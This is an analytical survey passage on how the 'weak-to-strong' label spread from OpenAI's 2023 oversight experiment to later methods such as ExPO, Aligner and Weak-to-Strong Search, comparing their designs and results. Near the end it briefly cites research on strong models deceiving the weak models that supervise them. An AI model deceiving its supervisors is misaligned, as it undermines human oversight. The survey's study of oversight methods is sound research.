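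One could still argue that ExPO and the alignment experiment are related, since in both a model ends up better than the material used to improve it, without access to better supervision. But the strong student draws on abilities from pretraining, whereas ExPO works, when it does, because preference training stopped while more of it would still have helped. Many other ways of improving a model with few resources would also fit this description, so the similarity doesn't show that ExPO derives from the experiment.

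By the checks set out earlier, ExPO shares neither the experiment's design nor its question. Zheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say they are concerned with the cost of alignment training and that model interpolation inspired their method.

Other alignment papers credit the source of the name. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) transfers the alignment of a weaker model to a stronger one. Its abstract names weak-to-strong generalization as the inspiration, explains it in a clause and presents the new method as an extension of the idea, though readers can disagree about how close the two are.

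### How ExPO lost its original name

Zheng and colleagues revised their paper four times, on 22 May 2024 and on 8 April, 24 May and 30 May 2025. The May 2024 version still has "Weak-to-Strong" in the title, as does the listing for an ICML workshop that summer. The final revision is called *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, as is the version they published in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

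The title most likely changed with the revision of 8 April 2025. The paper's file shrank from 1,164 to 954 kilobytes in that version and stayed the same size in the next two, which suggests that most of the rewriting happened then. The new abstract doesn't contain the words "weak" or "strong".

Neither the May 2024 version nor the final one lists the OpenAI paper in its references. A search for "Burns" does find a match, because Zheng and colleagues cite MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge that Collin Burns, the OpenAI paper's first author, helped write. An automated count that matched surnames would wrongly record a link to the 2023 experiment.

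The old name remains in other papers. NLSR, a December 2024 method for restoring safety training that later fine-tuning has damaged, calls ExPO's technique "weak-to-strong extrapolation". This was correct, since the phrase was ExPO's title at the time. But anyone who traces the phrase back from NLSR will reach ExPO, whose title no longer contains it, rather than OpenAI's work.

### Does a missing citation mean no influence?

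The 2023 experiment probably had no influence on the methods in either paper. Neither paper cites it, both cite other sources for their techniques, and nothing in ExPO requires the finding that strong students outperform weak supervisors. Its influence on the names is harder to judge, because researchers cite the sources of ideas and results much more consistently than the sources of phrases.

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described one way influence can leave no citation, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without mentioning its source, and eventually many of them no longer know the source. A biologist who refers to the double helix of DNA, for instance, seldom cites Watson and Crick's 1953 paper. In such cases a lack of citations can be a sign of great influence, and counting citations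 would badly underestimate it.

Obliteration doesn't fit the two papers very well. It normally takes years, since an idea first has to become common knowledge, but the jailbreaking paper appeared within seven weeks of OpenAI's and ExPO within twenty. Researchers also kept crediting the source long afterwards, as Zhu and colleagues did in 2025. And Merton was writing about ideas that people absorb and use, whereas ExPO doesn't use the experiment's idea. At most, the phrase had become familiar enough by early 2024 that it no longer seemed to need a source, which would be a much shallower influence than the one Merton had in mind.

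The shared label could also be a coincidence. "Weak" and "strong" are everyday words with a long history in machine learning, for example in boosting, which combines many poor predictors into a good one. Researchers were already calling small language models weak and large ones strong before December 2023. The label also naturally describes what ExPO does, and the name of its code repository, "LLM-Extrapolation", doesn't suggest an attempt to associate the method with OpenAI.

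OpenAI's paper was widely discussed, and its title begins with "Weak-to-Strong" followed by a noun. Within five months, two more papers about aligned language models appeared with titles of the same form, and the code repository for one of them has the same name as OpenAI's. Each of these facts could have another explanation, but together they make it likely that the phrase in at least one of the two papers came from OpenAI, directly or through other people.

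It is unclear whether anyone echoed the phrase deliberately. Authors might borrow a fashionable phrase to attract readers, or use an alignment label for a paper about defeating safety training because of the contrast. But authors who want readers to notice a connection usually cite the other work, so the missing citation counts slightly against a deliberate echo. It doesn't rule one out, since someone who wanted only the sound of the phrase might prefer not to invite a comparison.

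It is similarly unclear why ExPO's title changed. The authors or their reviewers may have thought that "weak-to-strong" wrongly suggested a link to OpenAI's work, that "model extrapolation" was clearer, or that the new title suited a version more focused on saving computation. Only the first reason would tell us much about how people understood the label.

Most plausibly, the phrase was already circulating and both papers used it because it fit. This explanation is more convincing for the jailbreaking paper, with its matching repository, than for ExPO, where independent invention is a serious possibility.

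Better evidence could settle some of this. A dated draft or an entry in a code repository's history that used the name before 14 December 2023 would show that the shared name was a coincidence. A citation of the OpenAI paper in the same authors' other work from early 2024 would show that they knew of it, but not that they took the name from it. Reviewers' comments on ExPO might explain why its title changed. The authors could also say where they got the name, though they may not remember.

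Patterns across many papers would help too. If the label arose independently, it should appear in the titles of language-model papers at a similar rate before and after December 2023. If authors used it to benefit from OpenAI's publicity, its use should rise sharply after the announcement and fall as attention faded. If obliteration occurred, the phrase should stay in use while the share of papers citing its source slowly declined. To tell these patterns apart, someone would have to read the papers and separate the different senses of the label, because more unrelated uses would also lower the share that cite OpenAI.

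## Aligner: training and correction under one name

In February 2024, Ji, Chen and colleagues, a team based at Peking University, posted a paper under the title *Aligner: Achieving Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction*. They trained a small model to correct a larger model's answers. Unlike the jailbreaking and ExPO papers, this first paper on Aligner cites OpenAI's 2023 experiment and discusses the connection at length.

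A developer can show the corrected answer to the user, which leaves the large model unchanged, or train the large model on it, which resembles the 2023 experiment. A diagram in the first version of the paper presents these uses as alternatives, under a title that covers both.

### How the small model learns to correct

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. From these answers they built about 50,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a corrected answer. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, paid annotators 27% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 7%. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and to leave harmless answers alone.

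The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the small model, called an Aligner, receives another model's answer along with the question and learns to produce the correction. Training maximizes

log P(correction | question, original answer)

In a warm-up stage, the Aligner is trained to copy answers unchanged before it is trained to correct them. The warm-up teaches it to keep what is already good.

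In one of the paper's examples, a parent is angry that a child watched videos without permission. Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, recommends taking the child's tablet away. The Aligner acknowledges the parent's anger and suggests talking to the child and letting them earn the tablet back.

Ji and colleagues argue that a small model can correct a large model's answers because editing an answer takes less ability than writing one. The large model has already supplied most of the content. The method works on the finished answer, so unlike proxy-tuning, it doesn't need the large model's token scores or a shared vocabulary, and it also works on commercial models that return only text. Its drawback is that a second model has to run for every answer.

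### Correction as the final output

The later version of the paper has the fuller tests of correction alone. Ji and colleagues applied the same Aligners to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4, with some checking by people, compared the corrected answers with the originals. The paper reports most results as a net win rate:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + ties + losses)

If corrected answers win 50 of 100 comparisons, tie 20 and lose 30, the net win rate is 20%. A positive rate means the judge preferred the corrections more often than the originals, but it doesn't measure how much better the corrections were.

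On two sets of questions about harmful subjects, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner achieved average net win rates of 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness. The abstract gives a much higher helpfulness figure, 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on reasoning about dialogues.

The same Aligner improved GPT-4's harmlessness much more than its knowledge and reasoning. The corrected answers had a net win rate of 26.9% over GPT-4's originals for harmlessness, but the reported improvements were only 0.7% on a test of general knowledge and 0.1% on mathematics. Part of the gain in helpfulness came from replacing short refusals with explanations. Corrected answers were about 60% longer than the originals for GPT-4 and more than three times as long for Claude 2. Added length can't explain all of the gains, though, since answers from the Llama 2 chat models became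 shorter.

In this use, the large model isn't trained, so if the developer removes the Aligner, the model's original answers return. Without a strong student that learns from a weaker model, the result can't be weak-to-strong generalization in the sense of the 2023 paper.

### Corrections as training data

The other use of Aligner does have a strong student, the large model. The large model answers a set of questions, the Aligner corrects the answers, and the researchers fine-tune the large model on the corrections. The large model then answers new questions without the Aligner.

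Ji and colleagues tried this with Alpaca-7B and two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, which they had made by training Llama 2 to follow instructions. None of the three had safety training. The table gives net win rates from the first version, averaged over the same two sets of questions, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second in each cell.

| Large model and Aligner | Corrected answers vs original model | Trained model vs original model | Trained model vs corrected answers |
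|---|---|---|---|
| 7B with 7B Aligner | +6.2% / +64.6% | +14.0% / +63.7% | −15.1% / +5.4% |
| 13B with 7B Aligner | +39.8% / +59.8% | +28.4% / +59.6% | −10.4% / +4.1% |
| 70B with 13B Aligner | +38.3% / +58.6% | +8.2% / +61.6% | −53.1% / +8.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning on the corrections of an Aligner less than a fifth of its size, the 70B model was much less harmful and slightly more helpful. On one of the two question sets, the trained model won 350 helpfulness comparisons, lost 287 and tied 44.

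The researchers also trained models with RLHF and DPO, using the Aligner's corrections as the preferred answers. These methods made the 7B model less harmful too, but much less helpful, with net helpfulness win rates of −38.9% and −51.3% against the original model. At 13B, one of the two runs made the model more helpful and the other made it less helpful. Ji and colleagues suggest that RLHF works poorly with answers the model didn't produce during that training.

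### What counts as success

Ji and colleagues report "one-step weak-to-strong generalization" at all three sizes, meaning that the trained model beat the original model (third column of the table). Burns and colleagues instead tested whether the student beats its supervisor, and a trained model can beat the original without beating its supervisor.

The last column is closer to the 2023 comparison because it measures the trained model against its training labels, the corrected answers. At every size, the trained model was slightly less harmful than those answers but also less helpful, and for the 70B model the loss of helpfulness was severe. Ji and colleagues attribute a related failure to the trained models' tendency to give conservative answers, which would also help explain the gain in harmlessness. So there is some sign of generalization beyond the labels in harmlessness, but the models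 fell short of the labels in helpfulness.

Even this comparison isn't quite right, because the corrected answers include whatever the Aligner kept from the large model's draft. In the 2023 experiment, the weak supervisor's labels contained nothing from its student. Here a 70B model can learn from its own knowledge, rewritten in a safer form. The first version of the paper acknowledges this difference in an appendix, which describes training on revised answers as "unlike the weak-to-strong setting".

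Models without safety training also have a lot of room to become less harmful, so almost any reasonable safety data might have produced a large gain. To measure how much of the possible gain the Aligner's corrections achieved, the researchers would have needed a strong ceiling, such as the 70B model trained directly on the corrections by GPT-4 and the human annotators. The paper reports neither this comparison nor PGR.

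The Aligner paper compares two versions of Alpaca-7B to find out which method works better. One was fine-tuned on the same 50,000 examples that had trained the Aligner, which is roughly how one would build a ceiling. The other was the original model with an Aligner added. The version with the Aligner won on helpfulness by 23.1% and practically tied on harmlessness. The paper does not use the fine-tuned version as a ceiling for the model trained on the Aligner's corrections.

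The published win rates don't allow a PGR calculation either, since each one compares only two sets of answers. The 7B results for helpfulness can't be reduced to a single score for each set. Against the original model, the trained model had a net win rate of 14.0% and the corrected answers had 6.2%, but when the judge compared the two directly, the corrected answers won by 15.1%.

An appendix to the first version also overstates what the 2023 experiment found. It describes weak-to-strong generalization as taking a strong model beyond the weak one and "even surpassing results refined using the ground truth labels". In the experiment, the students typically fell well short of those results, which were the strong ceiling.

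### A second round of correction

The first version connects the training use to an older proposal for supervising very capable systems, iterated distillation and amplification. In that proposal, people work with copies of an AI system to do more than the system could alone (amplification), then developers train a new system to reproduce the result (distillation) and repeat the process with it. Ji and colleagues treated the Aligner's correction as the amplification and fine-tuning on the corrections as the distillation.

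Correcting the trained model's answers did not give better results than correcting the original model's answers had, as it should have if the process worked. For the 70B model, the second set of corrections was somewhat less harmful than the first, with a net win rate of 11.9%, but far less helpful, at −50.1%. The 13B model showed the same pattern to a smaller degree. Ji and colleagues call this a consistent failure across all model sizes and see a conflict between the large model's usefulness and the Aligner's emphasis on safety. For oversight, this result is more informative than the first round's gain, since the hope behind such schemes is that improvements accumulate.

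### The five checks for each use

Because the paper covers two uses, the five checks for kinship with the 2023 experiment give two sets of answers:

| Check | Training on corrections | Showing corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Yes | Yes |
| Claimed kinship | Yes, with a stated difference | Yes, in passing |
| Weak supervision trains the strong model | Yes | No |
| Strong ceiling or PGR | No | No |
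| Question of oversight | Partly | Barely |

Training on Aligner's corrections is a modified version of the original weak-to-strong experiment, without its ceiling. Oversight is a secondary concern in the Aligner paper. Appendices in the first version discuss how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, but the main argument is about cost and access. The researchers estimate that aligning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of a 7B Aligner, and that RLHF takes 22.5 times as much.

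Showing corrections has little in common with the experiment except that a weaker model influences a stronger one's output. Yet the phrase "weak-to-strong correction" describes this use well, perhaps better than it describes the training. A reader who knew the 2023 paper could accept the name because of the training results and then apply it to the correction. The newsletter aisafetypapers, in *'Aligner', Debate, and the Unknowable*, introduced the method as "a new form of Weak-to-Strong", with no noun after it to show which use was meant. sevdeawesome, in *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, was more cautious and listed it under "Related Papers".

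### What changed with the new title

Ji and colleagues published the paper as *Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct* at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation. As with ExPO, the title lost "weak-to-strong" between the first version and publication.

The first version had Aligners of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The later version also replaced the largest with a 2-billion-parameter model. With this smallest Aligner correcting its answers, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 55.0% to 58.3%.

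Training on corrections is still in the paper, but under the heading of multi-round RLHF. The Aligner's correction and the large model's original answer serve as the better and worse answers in the next round of preference training. Ji and colleagues ran three rounds on a 7B model. Helpfulness rose each time and the model also became safer, whereas the usual procedure improved only helpfulness. They now present the Aligner as a source of synthetic data that stays close to what the large model writes. According to the abstract, this can break through the model's "performance ceiling". The phrase here means the limit of the model's own earlier performance and is unrelated to the strong ceiling of the 2023 experiment.

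The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" still appears in the discussion of related work, but there it now refers to correction instead of training. Ji and colleagues write that the Aligner achieves such generalization by refining the outputs of other models, such as a 70B model or GPT-4. They couldn't have trained GPT-4 on the corrections, so the term can't refer to training here.

The published paper doesn't explain the new title, and without a statement from its authors or reviewers, the reason for the change remains unknown. A footnote credits a reviewer with a suggestion, but the suggestion was about using prompts to direct the Aligner's corrections.

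The old label still appears elsewhere. PKU-Alignment's code repository for *Aligner* (2024) has the new title but keeps "weak-to-strong" among its topic tags. A page for *Aligner* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, has the original title and abstract.

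## Weak-to-strong search and its claim to be an instance of the experiment

In May 2024, a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory applied the label to steering a model during decoding. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has a large model write several versions of each passage and uses two small models, one tuned and one untuned, to pick the best ones. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 experiment, which the jailbreaking and ExPO papers do not. Its abstract calls the method "an instance of weak-to-strong generalization", and the NeurIPS 2024 version kept both the claim and the title.

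### Two descriptions of the same method

The paper justifies the claim in one sentence. The small models are usually weaker than the large one, so the method amounts to "enhancing the strong model with only weak test-time guidance". "Test-time" means while a model is in use rather than in training.

The underlying algorithm, chunk-level beam search, works with guides of any size, but Zhou and colleagues call it "weak-to-strong search" only when the guides are smaller than the model they steer. In the introduction, they write slightly more cautiously that one can view the method as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization when the guides are weaker.

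The abstract also describes the method as "a compute-efficient model up-scaling strategy". Mitchell and colleagues had already used "up-scaling" for steering a large model with a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned. Zhou and colleagues don't say where they got the word, but they name emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning as the most closely related work, so they very probably took it from that work.

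### A pair of models as a reward function

The method relies on the relation behind emulated fine-tuning, in which the change in log-probability from an untuned to a tuned model acts as a reward. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model, the full relation is:

reward = β × (log-probability under tuned − log-probability under untuned) + β log Z

Z is a normalizing constant that depends only on the prompt. It adds the same amount to every response to that prompt, and β only changes the scale, so neither affects which response ranks higher. That leaves a simple score:

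score = log-probability under tuned − log-probability under untuned

If tuning made a response e² (about 7.4) times as likely, the response scores 2.

Zhou and colleagues call this relation a duality because it works in both directions. Someone with a reward function can tune a small model on it to get a pair, while someone with only human preferences can train a pair with DPO to get a reward function. Many open models are available in both tuned and untuned versions, and those pairs need no further training.

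In the original mathematics, the untuned model appears in the reward and is also the model that the penalty keeps the result close to. Zhou and colleagues use a different model for each role. The small untuned model stays in the reward, but the penalty keeps the result close to the large model instead. One pair of small models, tuned and untuned, can therefore steer any large model.

### Scoring unfinished text

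An ordinary reward model rates only complete responses, which doesn't help a program decide between two half-written ones. The score from a pair of models doesn't have this problem. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each token:

score = Σ (log-probability of token under tuned − log-probability of token under untuned)

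A running total could still be misleading, since a response can start well and end badly. What a search needs is a value function, V, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Zhou and colleagues argue that the running total already provides one. Their derivation builds on work by Rafailov and colleagues from April 2024 and starts from a property of the tuned model. Before the last token, each term of the sum, multiplied by β, equals the change in V that the token causes:

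β × (term for one token) = V after the token − V before it

When the terms are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

β × (running total) = V now − V at the start

Suppose β is 1 and V is 2.0 for the bare prompt, 2.6 after one token and 2.3 after two. The two terms are 0.6 and −0.3, and their sum, 0.3, is the difference between 2.3 and 2.0. The starting value is the same for all responses to a prompt, so ranking them by running total gives the same order as ranking them by V. When a response is complete, its actual reward replaces V.

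V is the expected reward, minus the penalty for drifting, if the small tuned model were to write the rest of the response. The weak point is that in weak-to-strong search, the large model writes the rest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not achieve the predicted value, and they treat V as an approximate guide to how promising a beginning is.

### Chunk-level beam search

Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial responses and extends each one token at a time. Chunk-level beam search extends them by several tokens at once. It has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K) and the length of a continuation in tokens (L).

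1. The program starts with W copies of the prompt, each with an empty response.
2. The large model writes K continuations of each partial response by ordinary sampling, which produces W × K candidates.
3. The small tuned and untuned models score every candidate, counting from the start of the response.
4. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest scores and drops the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all the responses it has kept are complete, then outputs the one with the highest score. A response that finishes early stays in the competition unchanged.

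Here is one round with W = 2 and K = 2, using invented numbers. A user has asked how to get red wine out of a shirt. The program has kept two beginnings, "Blot the stain", with a score of 0.5, and "Red wine stains", with a score of 1.0. The large model continues each of them twice:

| Candidate | Log-probability, small tuned | Log-probability, small untuned | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
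| "Blot the stain with a cloth, then cover it in salt" | −20.0 | −23.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| "Blot the stain quickly, before it has time to dry" | −22.0 | −23.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| "Red wine stains are among the most common stains" | −18.0 | −19.0 | 1.0 | No |
| "Red wine stains come from pigments in the grape skins" | −25.0 | −24.0 | −1.0 | No |

Both survivors begin with "Blot the stain", although the other beginning scored higher before this round. The tuned model gives the third candidate the highest probability of the four, but that candidate is dropped because the untuned model gives it almost the same probability. The subtraction removes credit for text that is merely fluent or predictable. In the next round, the large model writes two continuations of each survivor.

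The score doesn't use the large model's own probabilities. They affect the output only because the large model writes the candidates, which keeps the output close to what it would normally produce. Because the program needs only text from the large model, it can steer commercial models that return nothing else and, unlike proxy-tuning, doesn't require a shared vocabulary.

### Best-of-N as a special case

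Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward. The large model writes N complete responses, and the program outputs the one with the highest reward. Chunk-level beam search does the same when W is 1, K is N and the chunks are long enough to hold a whole response. The search then has only one round, so the program never discards a bad beginning.

At the opposite extreme, L is 1 and K covers the whole vocabulary, which gives ordinary token-by-token beam search on the small models' score. The large model has influence only if K is limited, because otherwise every token is a candidate and the small models alone rank them.

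Shorter chunks and more candidates give the small pair more control but require more computation. Zhou and colleagues warn that more control isn't always better, because the search can produce text that scores well but is too far from what the large model would write. For a fair comparison, they gave best-of-N the same number of samples as the search, with N = W × K.

### GPT-2 as the guide

In the first experiments, models continued film reviews in a positive tone and summarized Reddit posts. For each task, an automatic "gold" reward model replaced human judges. It labeled the preference data used to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with DPO and graded the final results. Using the same reward model for both makes the measurements consistent, but scoring well on a known reward model is simpler than satisfying people.

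The tuned GPT-2 and its pre-DPO version then guided four larger pretrained models, with W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5. The table gives average gold rewards on 1,000 test prompts. The middle column comes from tests with W = 16 and K = 1, which give the same result as best-of-16 because every partial response survives to the end.

| Task and large model | Ordinary decoding | Best-of-16 | Weak-to-strong search |
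|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 Large | 2.13 | 4.04 | 4.84 |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 XL | 1.77 | 3.57 | 4.52 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 1.86 | 3.12 | 4.05 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3 8B | 1.92 | 3.16 | 4.20 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | −1.70 | −0.76 | 0.27 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 XL | −0.87 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.61 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.01 |

The sentiment reward is the logarithm of a classifier's odds that a review is positive. For GPT-2 XL, the search raised typical odds from about 6 to 1 to about 90 to 1. Emulated fine-tuning scored higher than the search on sentiment for the two GPT-2 models, after the researchers picked the best of five steering strengths. Zhou and colleagues suggest that replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", is enough for this task. Summaries need changes to longer stretches of text, and the search did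 best on them among the methods that leave the large model untrained.

On sentiment, the guide is weaker than the large models only in size. The tuned GPT-2 scores about 4.6 by itself, far above all the unguided large models and above both Llama models with guidance. On summaries, all the large models except GPT-2 Large are better than the tuned GPT-2 before any guidance, and guidance still improves them, bringing them close to the results of tuning them directly on the same preference data. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim weak-to-strong generalization for summarization but don't claim it for sentiment in the main experiments.

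The best settings also differed between tasks. With 16 candidates per round, GPT-2 XL produced its best summaries, with a reward of 1.01, when the program kept eight partial responses and tried two continuations of each. Keeping one partial response and trying 16 continuations gave −0.20. On sentiment, keeping one was slightly better than keeping eight, at 4.61 against 4.36. Short chunks worked best for sentiment and medium ones for summaries. A likely reason is that the running total predicts the final reward well when every word contributes to the tone, but less well when quality depends on the whole summary.

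### Steering Llama 3 and GPT-3.5

The harder test measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The researchers trained no models for it. One guiding pair was Zephyr 7B and the SFT checkpoint it came from, and the other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. The large models were already instruction-tuned.

The tuned Zephyr model had a win rate of 13.2% and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%. In the table, N is 16 for the two smaller Llama models and 4 for the others, and the search used matching numbers of candidates.

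| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

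The abstract features two of the Zephyr results, the rise from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5. The Tulu result for Llama 3 70B is more striking, because a pair of models that win fewer than one comparison in ten raised the win rate of a far better model by almost five points. The tuned Tulu model is barely better than the untuned one on this measure, at 9.5% against 9.0%, so a pair can evidently guide another model usefully even when neither model in the pair writes good answers.

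The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers ran beam search on the large models' own probabilities, without a guide, the results hardly changed. Llama 3 70B went from 34.4% to 34.9%, and Llama 3 8B fell by a point.

Much of the improvement came from choosing between complete answers, though, which doesn't require the search. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-4 accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points that Llama 3 70B gained and 3.6 of the 4.1 points that GPT-3.5 gained. Zhou and colleagues write that the search significantly outperformed best-of-N on GPT-3.5, but the half-point difference equals about four of the benchmark's 805 instructions. The search had few chances to steer GPT-3.5's answers because it worked in chunks of 100 tokens. Shorter chunks would have been expensive, since OpenAI's interface has to reprocess the whole text for every chunk.

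They also write that best-of-N and emulated fine-tuning mostly produce results between those of the weak and strong models. This is fairly accurate for emulated fine-tuning, which moved the two Llama 2 models by no more than about a point in either direction, but not for best-of-N, which improved on the unguided model in nine of the ten cases. None of this counts against weak guidance itself, because best-of-N also uses the small pair to choose responses.

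As in the sentiment task, the guide wasn't always the weaker model. Zephyr outperforms Llama-2-7B-chat, which is the same size, so the row for that model in the Zephyr results doesn't meet the paper's condition for weak-to-strong generalization.

### Later tests of the method

Four months later, several of the same researchers questioned how well the running total works as a value function. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared it with a separate model trained to predict the final reward of an unfinished response, and found that the trained predictor ranked chunks better. With the Tulu pair as the guide and W = K = 2, weak-to-strong search raised Llama-2-70B-chat from 16.9% to 18.6% on AlpacaEval, and the trained predictor raised it to 19.3%. The 7-billion-parameter chat model rose from 10.0% to 12.0% with weak-to-strong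 search and to 13.8% with the trained predictor.

The comparison isn't entirely even, since the trained predictor drew on one of the best reward models available at the time. But the running total was attractive mainly because it made such a predictor unnecessary, and doing without one seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Liu and colleagues found the tuned and untuned pair more useful for adjusting individual tokens, especially on sentiment, and said they had no theory to explain the difference. In their tests on the 70B model, chunk-level beam search added only a little time, while steering every token took much longer because the small models had to run at each step.

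Another group's test had mixed results. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used chunk-level beam search as a baseline for its own method, with a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models guiding eight larger ones. Two reward models graded the answers. Across the 16 comparisons with unguided decoding, the search did better in 11 and worse in five. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it beat every other method tested, including W2S-AlignTree, under both graders.

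Researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method, so the five losses may exaggerate the weakness. There is also some doubt about what the baseline computed, because the formula that Ding and colleagues give for scoring complete answers divides one log-probability by the other, where the original method subtracts them. Log-probabilities are negative, so division would favor the answers that tuning made less likely. This is probably a misprint, but the doubt makes the results weaker evidence.

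### The five checks

Weak-to-strong search clearly passes the first two checks. Zhou and colleagues cite the experiment and claim a connection to it in the abstract, introduction, method description and conclusion.

Weak-to-strong search fails the check on training because the large model's weights never change. An appendix to the NeurIPS version describes an exception, in which Zhou and colleagues used the score from the GPT-2 pair as the reward for training GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on the sentiment task. They report that weak-to-strong generalization "also occurs consistently during training", and compare the trained models with the tuned GPT-2's score of 4.6. A strong model that learns from a weaker model's signal and then outperforms that model is much closer to the 2023 design than anything in the main text. The researchers call these results preliminary,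 and the experiment mainly tested whether frequent rewards speed up training, which they did.

For sentiment and summaries, the weak-to-strong search team tuned the large models directly on the gold-labeled preferences. This provides a strong ceiling, though they don't call it one or report PGR. They have no ceiling on AlpacaEval because they couldn't reproduce the exact training of Zephyr and Tulu on larger models.

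The paper addresses a different question from the experiment's. It opens by arguing that fine-tuning large models is expensive and difficult, and adds that nobody can train a new large model for each person's values. This argument doesn't involve the problem that motivated Burns and colleagues, which is that people can't judge a model's work. The open questions that Zhou and colleagues list at the end are also mostly practical. They ask whether the method would work on reasoning and programming, where answers are right or wrong, and whether a purely pretrained model could serve as the untuned half of the pair. They come closest to the problem of oversight when they call for a search for failure modes and cite a paper on whether strong models might deceive the weak models that supervise them.

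## Later guidance methods that use the name, 2024 to 2026

Weak-to-strong search was one of several decoding methods to take the label. At first, researchers mostly used the label to name individual methods. By 2026 it had become a common term for any setup in which a small model guides a larger one, and papers that used it usually cited OpenAI's 2023 paper. One team used a decoding technique to produce training data for a strong model, which brought its method much closer to the original experiment.

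### Several specialists with changing weights

Proxy-tuning gives the difference between a small tuned model and a small untuned one the same weight at every token. A month after weak-to-strong search appeared, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, argued that this weight should vary. One token may depend on what a small model learned from math problems, and another on the large model's broader knowledge. Their method, dynamic logits fusion, keeps the earlier formula but chooses a new α for each token:

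score = large + α × (small tuned − small untuned)

The choice relies on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

Fan and colleagues assume that fine-tuning would move the large model's probabilities as far as it moved the small model's. At each step, the program tries up to 20 values of α, generally between 0 and 2, and keeps the one that brings these two distances closest to each other. It measures each distance in both directions because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ.

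Suppose there are only two possible tokens. Tuning raised the small model's probability for the first from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.11. The large model gives that token only 5%. With α = 1, the formula raises this to 12%, a divergence of just 0.04. An α of about 1.5 gives the best match when divergence is measured in both directions, and it raises the probability to 19%. The more confident the large model is in another token, the larger the α the method chooses.

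The method can also use several small models, each tuned for a different task. The full formula gives each small model its own weight, but the program applies only one of these models at each token to save time.

In the main tests, 7B specialists guided the 13B Llama 2 model. The first column below gives average scores on five benchmarks, with a separate specialist for each. For the second column, the program could choose from four specialists, and half of the score came from MMLU, a general knowledge test that none of them had trained for.

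| | One specialist per task | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 44.1 | 34.9 |
| 13B, untuned | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| 13B, proxy-tuning | 44.4 | not tested |
| 13B, dynamic logits fusion | 46.1 | 39.4 |
| 13B, fine-tuned | 47.8 | 45.7 |

According to the abstract, the method closes the gap to full fine-tuning by 96.4% in the first case and 86.3% in the second. These figures come from dividing the method's average score by that of full fine-tuning (46.09 / 47.79 and 39.42 / 45.68), without setting a starting point for the gap. By the same calculation, the untuned 13B model would already have closed 83% of the second gap. The method closes about 90% of the first gap and 19% of the second if they are measured from the untuned 13B model, as in the proxy-tuning paper, or about 54% and 42% if they are measured from the fine-tuned 7B models, as in PGR.

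The result with one specialist per task is good by any of these measures, though changing α at each token added only 1.7 points to proxy-tuning. The result with four specialists is weak. The guided model scored 51.3 on MMLU, almost the same as without guidance. It averaged 27.5 on the specialists' four training tasks, compared with 24.6 for the untuned 13B model and 34.0 for a single 7B model trained on all four.

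### A small model writes the opening

Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced Weak-to-Strong Decoding in *Well Begun is Half Done*. They had noticed that pretrained models have more trouble beginning a good answer than continuing one, so in their method a small aligned model starts the reply and a large pretrained model finishes it.

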